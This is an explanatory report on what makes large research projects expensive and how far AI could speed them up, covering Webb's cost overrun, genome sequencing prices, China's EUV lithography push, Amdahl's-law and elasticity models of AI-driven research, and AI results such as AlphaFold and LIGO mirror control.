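### How much of Webb's overrun was waste?

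The size of Webb's overrun depends heavily on which estimate its cost is compared with. The final plan of $9.7 billion was about 19 times the 1997 figure, 95% above the 2009 baseline and only 9% above the 2011 estimate. A low first estimate can make a project look much more wasteful than it was. In Webb's case, the 2010 panel concluded that the money NASA had spent by then had "not been wasted."

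The $4.7 billion increase since the 2009 baseline came in three steps:

| Period | Increase | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 baseline to 2010 panel | $1.5 billion | Costs missing from the baseline; postponed work |
| 2010 panel to 2011 plan | $2.3 billion | Slower funding; a more thorough estimate |
| 2011 plan to 2018 plan | $0.8 billion | Mistakes and delays in testing |

Most of the last $0.8 billion increase was probably avoidable, but the $2.3 billion increase before it is harder to judge. The panel had said that Webb could launch in 2015 if NASA spent $710 million on it in 2011, but the project got only $515 million that year. The panel also warned that it hadn't had time for a detailed estimate, so its $6.5 billion figure may have been too low. Waste would account for about a third of the final cost if it included all of both increases, and less than a tenth if it included only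 the last one.

But a low estimate does real damage too. It leads to budgets that are too small, which force managers to postpone work and pay more for it later. It also delays other projects. In 2011 NASA expected that its next large space telescope would have to wait until Webb launched.

### What could AI project management fix?

AI looks most useful for preventing mistakes. The board traced Webb's solvent and voltage problems to poorly written procedures, and AI could check every procedure against the manufacturer's instructions before anyone touched the hardware. Preventing all of Webb's human errors would have saved around $600 million, or 6% of the final cost.

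AI could also produce detailed cost estimates quickly and update them every month. But NASA already had a better estimate for Webb in 2008, when its own independent cost estimators put the cost $0.5 billion higher than the figure its leaders approved. Over the next nine quarters, the project rated its costs red, the worst rating, seven times. Headquarters treated this as a problem with the contractor and didn't correct the budget.

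Politicians control much of the rest. AI can't make Congress fund a telescope steadily, and it can't keep experienced staff when the government wants a smaller workforce. NASA lost nearly 22% of its civil servants in 2025, and 25 of its 36 major projects have reported effects from the losses.

Governments also decide how much independent review they want. In March 2025 the US energy secretary ordered the department to limit independent reviews of projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion, according to GAO's *Department of Energy*. Officials said the changes would make the department more efficient, but GAO warned that they could make estimates less reliable and delay the discovery of problems, Legis1 reports. As of March 2026, the department had paused the revision of its rules. AI could make such reviews much cheaper, but whoever controls the budget would still have to act on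 the findings.

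## Why does repeating an old achievement get cheaper while the frontier gets dearer?

Avoiding all the waste on the Webb telescope would have cut its cost by at most about a third, but repeating an old achievement can become millions of times cheaper. The best-documented example is sequencing a human genome, which means reading the order of the roughly three billion chemical building blocks, or bases, in a set of human DNA.

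### The price of a human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international effort that finished in 2003, cost the United States $2.7 billion, including spending on new technology, the genomes of laboratory animals and research on ethics. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American part, estimates that sequencing the first human genome cost $500 million to $1 billion, and that sequencing a second in 2003 would have cost about $50 million. The second would therefore have cost between a tenth and a twentieth as much as the first, even without a new kind of machine.

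Since 2001, NHGRI has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. The first three rows below come from its staff's history, Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, and the last comes from Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. The final column shows how far costs would have fallen if they had halved every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

| Date | Cost per genome | Fall since previous row | Fall at the pace of Moore's law |
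|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | – | – |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 13-fold | 8-fold |
| January 2012 | $7,666 | 930-fold | 4-fold |
| 2022 | $525 | 15-fold | Over 30-fold |

The cost of sequencing fell faster than Moore's law mainly in the four years after 2007, when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. Short fragments are hard to put in order, so a computer matches them to an existing human genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio point out that the cheaper genomes therefore depended on the expensive first one.

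The curve shows estimates rather than the actual costs of sequencing genomes. NHGRI multiplies the cost of reading a million bases by 3,000, the size of the genome in millions of bases, and then by the number of times the machines have to read each base. In October 2005 that gave $767 × 3,000 × 6, or $13.8 million. The centres were mostly sequencing other species at the time. The dog genome, which is about as long as the human one, cost around $30 million.

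NHGRI counts labour, supplies, overheads and the cost of the machines spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, the development of better methods, and most of the analysis that turns raw data into a list of a person's genetic differences.

Sequencing costs fell more slowly after 2012, probably in part because a single company, Illumina, came to dominate the market. Several competitors launched machines in 2022. Illumina (2025) gave a price of about $200 per genome, and in February 2026 Element Biosciences announced a machine that could sequence a genome for $100, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune (2026). Ultima Genomics (2026) announced the latest figure, $60, in October.

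Manufacturers' prices often cover little more than the supplies for each run, so they aren't comparable with NHGRI's figures. Customers pay much more for a usable result. Human Longevity (2026) sells a genome that meets clinical standards for $599, ten times Ultima's figure.

### Computers, old chips, generic drugs and hospital accelerators

Computing power has become cheaper on a similar scale. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, cost about $8 million and could do up to 160 million calculations a second. A hobbyist's computer that costs less than $100 can now do several billion.

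Amateurs can make chips using old methods. By 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, had made working chips in his parents' garage with secondhand equipment. The chips had features about as small as those of Intel's first processor, from 1971, but fewer transistors. Designers who need something more advanced can share a 130 nm wafer with other customers and pay a few hundred dollars for a small piece of it.

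New equipment for old nodes is still expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) describes a Chinese government contract of about $16 million for one lithography machine that can print 110 nm features. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that an advanced EUV machine costs more than $200 million. The older type therefore still costs about one-twelfth as much. Old chips are cheap largely because the fabs that make them paid for their machines long ago.

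Generic drugs are cheap because their makers don't have to repeat the original trials. A company copying a pill usually gives the original and the copy to a few dozen healthy volunteers and compares how much of the drug reaches the blood. The FDA wants the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts, roughly its range of plausible values, to lie between 80% and 125%. This typically costs a few million dollars, compared with the government estimate of $516 million for a new drug.

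Those cheap copies also make new drugs more expensive to develop, because of Scannell's "better than the Beatles" problem.

Copies of drugs made in living cells are much harder to develop. Small changes in how a company grows the cells can alter the drug, and the original maker keeps its process secret. Developing such a copy can cost $100 million or more.

Hospitals worldwide have more than 10,000 linear accelerators for treating cancer, which cost a few million dollars each. Most accelerate electrons to between 6 and 20 million electronvolts (MeV), which was close to the frontier of physics in the early 1940s. Proton treatment needs up to about 250 MeV. Doctors at Berkeley first tried it in 1954, using a research machine whose magnet weighed about 4,000 tons.

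Stronger magnets have since made proton machines much smaller. The bending formula for colliders gives a 250 MeV proton a turning radius of 1.6 m at 1.5 tesla and 27 cm at 9 tesla. A proton treatment centre still costs tens of millions of dollars, partly because it needs thick shielding and heavy equipment to aim the beam.

### Why copies get cheaper

Someone who repeats an achievement knows that it is possible and which approach worked. Much of the information that was expensive to produce is also free to use, such as the reference genome or the trial results for an old drug.

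Practice and mass production reduce costs further. Manufacturers often find that each doubling of their total output cuts the cost per unit by a fixed share, commonly around 20%:

cost after n doublings = first cost × 0.8ⁿ

After total output has doubled ten times, the cost is about a tenth of what it was at first. Between 2001 and 2022, the total output of NHGRI's centres doubled about 20 times, and the cost of reading a million bases of DNA halved almost as many times, from $5,292 to $0.006. Practice can't explain all of the drop in cost. The centres' combined yearly budget fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, so they produced more partly because sequencing had become cheaper.

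A large market lets companies spread the cost of a machine over many customers. Ultima Genomics says one of its largest machines will be able to sequence more than 60,000 genomes a year. If such a machine cost $3 million and lasted three years, it would add about $17 to the cost of each genome. At a tenth of that output, it would add about $167.

Other industries often pay to develop the components. Hospital accelerators use microwave equipment that engineers improved for wartime radar, and sequencing machines use cameras and computer chips that became cheap because of much larger markets.

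### Why there is no cheap LHC

Few of these savings apply to the LHC. CERN has published the LHC's design, and manufacturers made more than 1,200 copies of its main magnet, but nobody has ordered a second LHC. Its biggest costs, such as tunnels and large superconducting magnets, also haven't fallen much.

By Shiltsev's formula, a copy of the Large Hadron Collider, with a 27 km tunnel, a collision energy of 14 TeV and 150 MW of power, would cost roughly $13 billion in 2014 dollars. The original cost $7–11 billion by the same accounting, so the copy would probably be more expensive, mainly because its builders would have to dig the tunnel.

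Physicists could now produce the Higgs boson, the LHC's most famous discovery, for less than the LHC cost. They know the particle's mass, so they could design a smaller machine around it. HALHF, the proposed plasma collider, would do this for about 3.8 billion Swiss francs if its untested technology works.

### China's attempt to copy EUV

TSMC can buy an EUV machine from ASML, but export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from doing so. China therefore has to reproduce the machine and much of the industry behind it. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

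A team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's is about the size of a school bus. Some of its parts came from older ASML machines, and others reached China through secondhand markets.

The project needed former ASML engineers as well as money and published research. People familiar with it told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without those engineers. China had offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates also take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera at each desk records their work.

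Tom's Hardware reports that the prototype produces EUV light but had not printed a wafer by August 2026. More than 3,000 researchers are reportedly working on the programme. In October Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

The power and efficiency of Chinese light sources can be compared with ASML's earlier results:

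| Chinese result | Nearest ASML result |
|---|---|
| 15 W from the start-up Langdao Silex | 10 W in 2011 |
| About 100 W from a group in Harbin | 100 W in 2014 or soon after |
| 3.42% of laser energy converted to EUV light | 2.5% in 2013, over 5% in 2015–16 |

*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports the first result, and Tom's Hardware reports the other two. By these measures, China is roughly where ASML was five to eight years before volume production. But three separate teams achieved the results, and none of the figures measures how long a source can run without breaking down.

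China is further behind in optics. The Shenzhen team has struggled to obtain anything as precise as the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. TrendForce reports that analysts at the bank UBS compare China's overall capabilities to ASML's in about 2004 and think China is unlikely to have EUV machines within ten years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts also doubt China can develop a viable machine in that time.

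The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Low and colleagues expect large-scale production in 2037–2039. They took the 12 to 14 years that ASML needed after a comparable stage and added them to 2025. These dates don't necessarily conflict, because a prototype that makes a few working chips would still be far from a machine that can run profitably in a fab.

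Low and colleagues' forecast relies on one company's history, and they give several reasons why China could be faster. China can skip failed approaches, such as ASML's early work on xenon instead of tin, and it has far more state money. AI could help with software and simulation, although they expect physical experiments to remain a bottleneck. But Chinese suppliers have less experience, and chipmakers have been reluctant to test inferior machines on their production lines.

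China has also had trouble copying the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. It planned to make about five advanced ones in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier test machine resembled a model ASML launched in 2008, and that delays at Japanese suppliers limited production. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), China's leading machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

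### When many cheap experiments can replace an expensive one

Cheap copies give more people access to research tools, but they advance the frontier only if many small results can add up to a large one. This is often possible in genetics. Most common genetic differences only slightly affect disease risk, so researchers need very large groups to detect the effect. Sequencing 100,000 people would have cost $4.7 billion at the January 2010 rate, compared with $20 million at $200 each.

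Lower costs therefore let researchers ask new questions. In the early 2000s, NHGRI's centres sequenced individual species such as the chicken, the chimpanzee and the honeybee. From 2015 they studied groups of tens or hundreds of thousands of people to look for the causes of heart disease and other common illnesses. Countries can now run such studies themselves. In November, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a major sequencing award for the third phase of Singapore's national precision medicine programme.

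These studies can show drug companies which proteins to target, but a company still has to test the drug in patients.

In astronomy, an array of small telescopes can replace a large one for studying faint galaxies, but not for seeing fine detail.

Small particle accelerators can't replace a large collider, because a collision can use only the energy of the particles in it. If 10,000 hospital accelerators each gave an electron 20 MeV, the total would be 200 GeV, more than the 125 GeV needed for the mass of a Higgs boson, but none of them could produce one.

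## How much faster can research go if thinking is free but experiments are not?

Suppose AI did all the thinking in a research project instantly and for nothing, while building the factory, digging the tunnel or running the trial took as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the time saved. Gene Amdahl published it in 1967 to show how little it helps to add processors when part of a computer program has to run one step at a time, and the same arithmetic applies to research.

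Let p be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and let s be how many times faster AI makes the thinking. Thinking then takes p/s of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − p:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Speed-up if thinking is 20 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
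| 0.5 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 |

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address about 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, but only about 30% in commercial aviation, because aircraft makers also have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators. Even if AI removed those shares of the delay entirely, mathematics could advance at most 10 times as fast as now, and aviation 1.4 times as fast.

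Data on how long each stage of drug development takes allow a rough check. FDA review, which is mostly reading and answering questions, takes 16 of the 117 months, so making it instant would make the whole process 1.16 times as fast. The other stages also involve some thinking, so the maximum speedup from making all thinking instant is higher.

*Between Spark and Silicon*, which works through the p = 0.2 case for chip design, adds that real projects don't run strictly in sequence. Engineers often think while they wait for a wafer, and speeding up that thinking saves no time. People can also use faster thinking to do more in the same time instead of finishing sooner, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calls Gustafson's law. For example, a laboratory might compare a thousand designs before building one, and get a better machine on the same date.

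### Can thinking replace apparatus?

Amdahl's law treats thinking and experiments as separate jobs, but researchers can sometimes substitute one for the other. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily they can do this. If the elasticity is zero, researchers need thinking and apparatus in fixed proportions. If it is above 1, enough thinking could make up for having very little apparatus.

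A standard production function, with equal weight on each input, is:

output = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × apparatus^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

The effect of unlimited thinking follows in four steps:

1. Start with one unit of thinking and one of apparatus, so output is 1.
2. Take an elasticity of 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1.
3. Keep the apparatus fixed and let thinking grow without limit. Thinking^−1 is 1 ÷ thinking, so it shrinks to zero.
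4. That leaves (½)^−1, so output can never rise above 2.

If the elasticity is 0.83, then ρ is −0.2 and the last step gives (½)^−5, or 32. A modest change in the elasticity therefore raises the ceiling 16-fold.

| Elasticity | ρ | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
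| 1 | 0 | 32 | No limit |

The ceilings in the last column come from Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The second-to-last column shows that even a thousandfold increase in thinking leaves output far below the highest ceilings, so those ceilings matter less than they seem to. The first row is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5.

The result also depends on the weight given to each input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 and gives thinking a weight of 70%, because labour accounts for about that share of American research spending. A thousandfold increase in thinking then raises research output about 126-fold, before any allowance for duplicated work or for ideas getting harder to find. With the same weight and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises only 3.3-fold.

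A 70% weight is too high for the most expensive instruments. CERN's feasibility study for its next collider cost less than 1% of the construction estimate.

### What laboratories could do with the money they save

If thinking becomes free, a laboratory can spend the money it used to spend on thinking on more apparatus. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) includes this shift in its model, which uses an elasticity of 0.5 and assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines, buildings and materials.

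If everything in that third became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, which is 1.5 squared, because the laboratory also has 1.5 times as much to spend on the remaining tasks. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, while accelerators and telescopes stay as they are, the speed-up falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

In those cases, people still do their own research tasks. Jones finds much larger gains when AI does some of these tasks too, up to fourfold if it does a quarter of them and up to 225-fold if it does 90%. But these upper limits also assume infinitely productive apparatus. If apparatus accounts for 80% of a project's spending and doesn't improve, Jones's formula gives a maximum gain of about 1.6-fold, even if all other work is free.

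Jones concludes that superintelligent AI could greatly speed up pure mathematics or software design, but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly. He points out that a modest acceleration would still matter a great deal over time. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times higher than today.

### How good is the evidence on the elasticity?

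Much of the evidence comes from manufacturing. The research group Epoch, whose sceptical case Davidson answers, cites an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies that research could go at most five to six times faster. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, also borrow an elasticity from manufacturing. They argue that extra intelligence gradually stops helping if the physical side of production doesn't grow. For example, a better controller can reduce waste in a car factory, but the machines can still move only so fast.

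Davidson reports that economists' estimates for the wider economy imply ceilings from about 2 to 100. He thinks the true figure for AI research is at the high end or above it, partly because most estimates cover short periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce has too few machines, but its managers can eventually reorganise the work. Over long periods, an elasticity close to 1 fits economic growth fairly well.

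Jones has evidence from research itself. In 2019, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field. However, they measured how the people on a team combine, not how people combine with machines. Jones also argues from experience that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as much.

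A reader of Davidson's post objected that the formula also limits what better apparatus can do, because thinking and apparatus enter it symmetrically. At an elasticity of 0.7, AI researchers who started with an abacus would become only five or six times as productive if they got unlimited computing power. That is absurd, so a single elasticity probably can't describe changes this large.

### AI research has an expensive instrument too

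AI researchers test their ideas by training models on thousands of specialised chips. This computing power, which they call compute, is their equivalent of a particle physicist's collider. If each new advance needs more compute, there is a limit to how much AI that does their thinking can speed up AI research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how compute per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

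The answer depends on how experiments are measured. Measuring them by raw compute gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling on the speed of research. The elasticity falls to about zero if only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and extra thinking would then achieve nothing without extra experiments. A unit of compute had become much cheaper, but the largest models had grown so quickly that a near-frontier experiment had become more expensive.

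We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training.

Davidson doubts that researchers need near-frontier experiments. He says the number they could run fell over the previous decade, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter, because total compute grew enormously over the same period.

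He also argues that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Overall, he puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software without extra hardware at 10–40%. He defines "explosive" as a gain in under a year equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI research is to speeding itself up without more people or chips. For that to happen, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues roughly estimate that the gain per point in recent years was 9%, and they think it has been rising.

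### Can better thinking reduce the number of experiments?

The main objection to Amdahl's law is that p describes how people do research now. Better thinking could also let researchers skip experiments, choose cheaper ones or invent a new technique. If f is the fraction of the experimental time that remains and thinking is instant, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) × f)

Suppose a project takes two years of thinking and four experiments of two years each, one after another.

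| Change | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 8 years | 1.25 |
| Instant thinking, two experiments avoided | 4 years | 2.5 |
| Same, and each remaining experiment takes half as long | 2 years | 5 |

A tenfold speed-up would require better thinking to eliminate seven-eighths of the experimental time.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), expects about that much in biology. He runs the AI company Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in high hopes for AI, but he takes the limits seriously. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps when everything else stays the same. He names five possible limits on those returns: the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaotic or complicated systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

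Amodei is close to the sceptics on particle physics. Physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Amodei thinks AI could fit 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10. He argues that a few new tools, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of biology's progress, and that the same few people often invent them. Gene editing with CRISPR, for example, was delayed by the lack of an idea. Researchers have known about this bacterial defence system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. However, Amodei chose his examples from discoveries that succeeded. Including promising ideas that failed in the laboratory might make experiments look more important.

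Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, suggest another way to estimate the gain. They multiply together scientists' productivity in finding questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. Doubling any one of these doubles the total, even if testing gets no faster. They measure productivity at the design stage by the chance that a test succeeds. If that chance is 1 in 12, scientists need 12 tests on average. Choosing the candidate perfectly would eliminate 11 of them, after which only faster testing would help.

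Drug candidates have about this success rate. Avoiding every failure would cut the average cost of an approved drug by two-thirds, so a company could develop three times as many drugs for the same money. But the trials of each successful drug would still take as long, so a patient waiting for a particular treatment would gain little.

A new technology can save more than a better choice of experiments, as SPARC's superconducting tape did, but researchers may have to wait years for manufacturers to make it well enough.

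### Are the remaining experiments irreducible?

Defenders of the bottleneck view can reply that AI will remove the easy experiments first and leave those that thinking cannot replace. Amodei partly agrees. He doubts that AI could produce a century of biological progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and redesign some hardware a minimum number of times.

The reply is strongest when researchers need to see something happen. A collider has to reach the energy at which a particle appears, and ASML's engineers had to wait for their mirrors to wear out.

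It is weaker when the wait comes from how people organise the work. If Rapidus meets its 15-day target for urgent wafers, it will cut the usual wait by seven-eighths, the same reduction the ten-year project needed to go ten times faster.

Drug trials fall between these cases. Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug could get from start to finish in about a year. A more effective drug can be tested on fewer patients, but researchers still have to wait for a slow disease to progress. A one-year total is therefore plausible for infections but not for most chronic diseases. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, for example, needs a year for follow-up alone.

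*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how easily researchers can check their results. A computer can check a mathematical proof, for example. The paper also suggests using AI to ease bottlenecks, such as finding patients for trials.

Better ideas might have avoided between a third and just over half of the delay in EUV, which gives some support to both sides.

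### Could cheap thinking slow research down?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, doubt that more thinking would necessarily produce more progress. They report that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed steady or slowed. They say that using AI to help scientists write more papers is like adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

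Narayanan and Kapoor think scientists' limited attention is part of what slows progress. Nobody can read everything, so researchers in crowded fields stick to famous papers and miss new ideas. Mistakes add to the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor found that errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also worry that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep a bad theory, as happened with the theory that the planets circle the Earth.

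If AI produces plausible but wrong ideas faster than laboratories can test them, time on expensive instruments becomes even scarcer. This seems a greater danger in academic science than in chipmaking, where a company soon learns that a chip doesn't work and loses money if it ignores the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could also help catch errors, if journals and funders reward people for finding them.

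### Cheaper construction and richer funders

AI could also reduce the cost of the apparatus. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid technological progress would lead to an "industrial explosion", in which physical production grows much faster than it does now. Kording and Marinescu are more cautious, because robots have improved far more slowly than software.

If robots halved the cost of excavation for CERN's next collider, the total cost would fall by about 16%, roughly as much as CERN could save by building the reduced version. Halving the total would also require much cheaper magnets, accelerating equipment and detectors.

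Economic growth could make the same machine easier to afford. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, that automating all cognitive work would raise economic output by 50%. Cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy, and Amdahl's law with p = 1/3 gives that increase. If CERN's budget grew in proportion, its contribution to the collider would rise from about 10 billion francs to 15 billion. With the private pledges, that would cover the full construction cost at today's prices.

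But the money might come too late. Agrawal and colleagues also cite a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation raises output by only 4% after 20 years and 19% after 40. A 4% increase would give CERN another 0.4 billion francs towards its gap of 4.5 billion.

Prices would probably change too. When machines take over some kinds of work, wages tend to rise in the jobs that still need people, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. If those jobs include digging tunnels and assembling magnets, the collider would become more expensive as its funders became richer. Economic growth would therefore help CERN most if robots could do much of the building.

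## Has AI yet replaced expensive instruments or got more out of them?

AI systems have done enough scientific work to test some of these predictions. They have solved problems that need no apparatus, predicted results that laboratories used to measure, improved existing machines and run experiments with less human help.

### Calculations in mathematics and physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents solved important open problems in mathematics in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians need no apparatus to check a proof, so nothing physical slowed this work.

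Much of theoretical physics needs no apparatus either. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. The AI agents tested on these problems got no hints, but they could write programs and, in one version of the test, search the web.

| AI model | Correct with web search | Correct without it | Cost of all 50 with web search |
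|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list prices |

Each agent had only one attempt at each problem, so luck could explain small differences in the scores. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained errors. As recently as February 2025, AI models had failed most of the research-level problems in a different collection, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025).

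One of the 50 problems was to find the width of the streaks that form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. Researchers could measure this in a wind tunnel, but the agents could simulate it instead because physicists trust the equations for flowing fluids. Physicists have no equally trusted equations for particles that no collider has yet produced.

The problems were also fairly routine. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to give a new answer. According to Chandra and colleagues, agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and people still have to choose what to work on. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first one is too hard.

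### AlphaFold and protein structures

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best example of AI replacing measurements. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists usually measure these shapes by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, often at a synchrotron, or by freezing the protein and imaging it with an electron microscope that costs millions of dollars. Measuring one shape can take months or years.

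In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large. DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted structures, over 1,000 times as many as biologists had measured.

AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. At a commonly quoted replacement cost of $100,000 each, they would cost about $17 billion to measure again, more than the LHC cost under American accounting. AlphaFold made this old investment far more useful, but a field without a comparable archive would have to pay for the measurements before it could copy the method.

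The predictions are also not quite as accurate as measurements. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2024) compared them with X-ray data for about 100 proteins. Predictions typically differed from the measured structure by 1.0 ångström, while two measurements of the same protein in different crystals typically differed by 0.6. Some predictions were badly wrong even where AlphaFold's confidence scores were high. The version tested also ignored drugs and other molecules attached to the protein, although a later version can include them.

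Biologists still add more than 10,000 measured structures to the archive each year. AlphaFold helps them do this, because an approximate shape makes X-ray data much easier to interpret. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new structures. Some of that difference may be because productive laboratories adopted it sooner.

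### Quieter mirrors at LIGO

LIGO detects gravitational waves, the ripples in space produced when black holes or neutron stars collide. Each of its two American detectors sends laser light down two 4 km arms and compares the beams that mirrors reflect back. Even a strong wave has the same effect as moving a mirror by about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. Tides and ground vibrations disturb the mirrors roughly ten trillion times as much.

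A control system therefore has to keep the mirrors steady. But its sensors are noisy, and some of that noise reaches the mirrors when the system pushes on them. The noise drowns out faint signals between 10 and 30 Hz, where LIGO could otherwise observe heavier black holes and get earlier warning of neutron-star collisions. Weaker pushes add less noise but may let a mirror swing out of control.

Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, used reinforcement learning to find a better compromise:

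1. They measured how the mirrors respond and built a simulation from the data.
2. A program practised in the simulation and received a score for keeping the mirror aligned, another for adding little noise between 8 and 30 Hz, and a third for adding little above 40 Hz. The scores were multiplied, so a bad result on one spoiled the total.
3. They loaded the finished program into LIGO's existing control system.

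On the detector in Livingston, Louisiana, the new controller cut control noise between 10 and 30 Hz more than 30-fold, and up to 100-fold at some frequencies. The team needed no new mirrors or lasers. It replaced the controller for only one of the hundreds of motions LIGO has to stabilise, though it chose the most difficult mirror-alignment loop. The tests lasted well over an hour in total. Astronomers will see further only if engineers also quieten the other loops and reduce other kinds of noise.

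### New layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

AI can also search for better detector designs before anyone builds them. Ten optical parts can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, far too many to try one by one. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) started with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters whose settings a program could adjust. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so the program could change the layout by changing settings.

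It found 50 layouts that beat LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade, in simulation. For a fair comparison, Krenn and colleagues first optimised Voyager's own settings for each type of signal. A more sensitive detector sees proportionally further in every direction, so:

number of events detected ∝ sensitivity³

For the aftermath of neutron-star collisions, the best layout was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, which would let astronomers detect nearly 70 times as many events. For supernovae, it was 1.6 times as sensitive, which would let them detect nearly four times as many.

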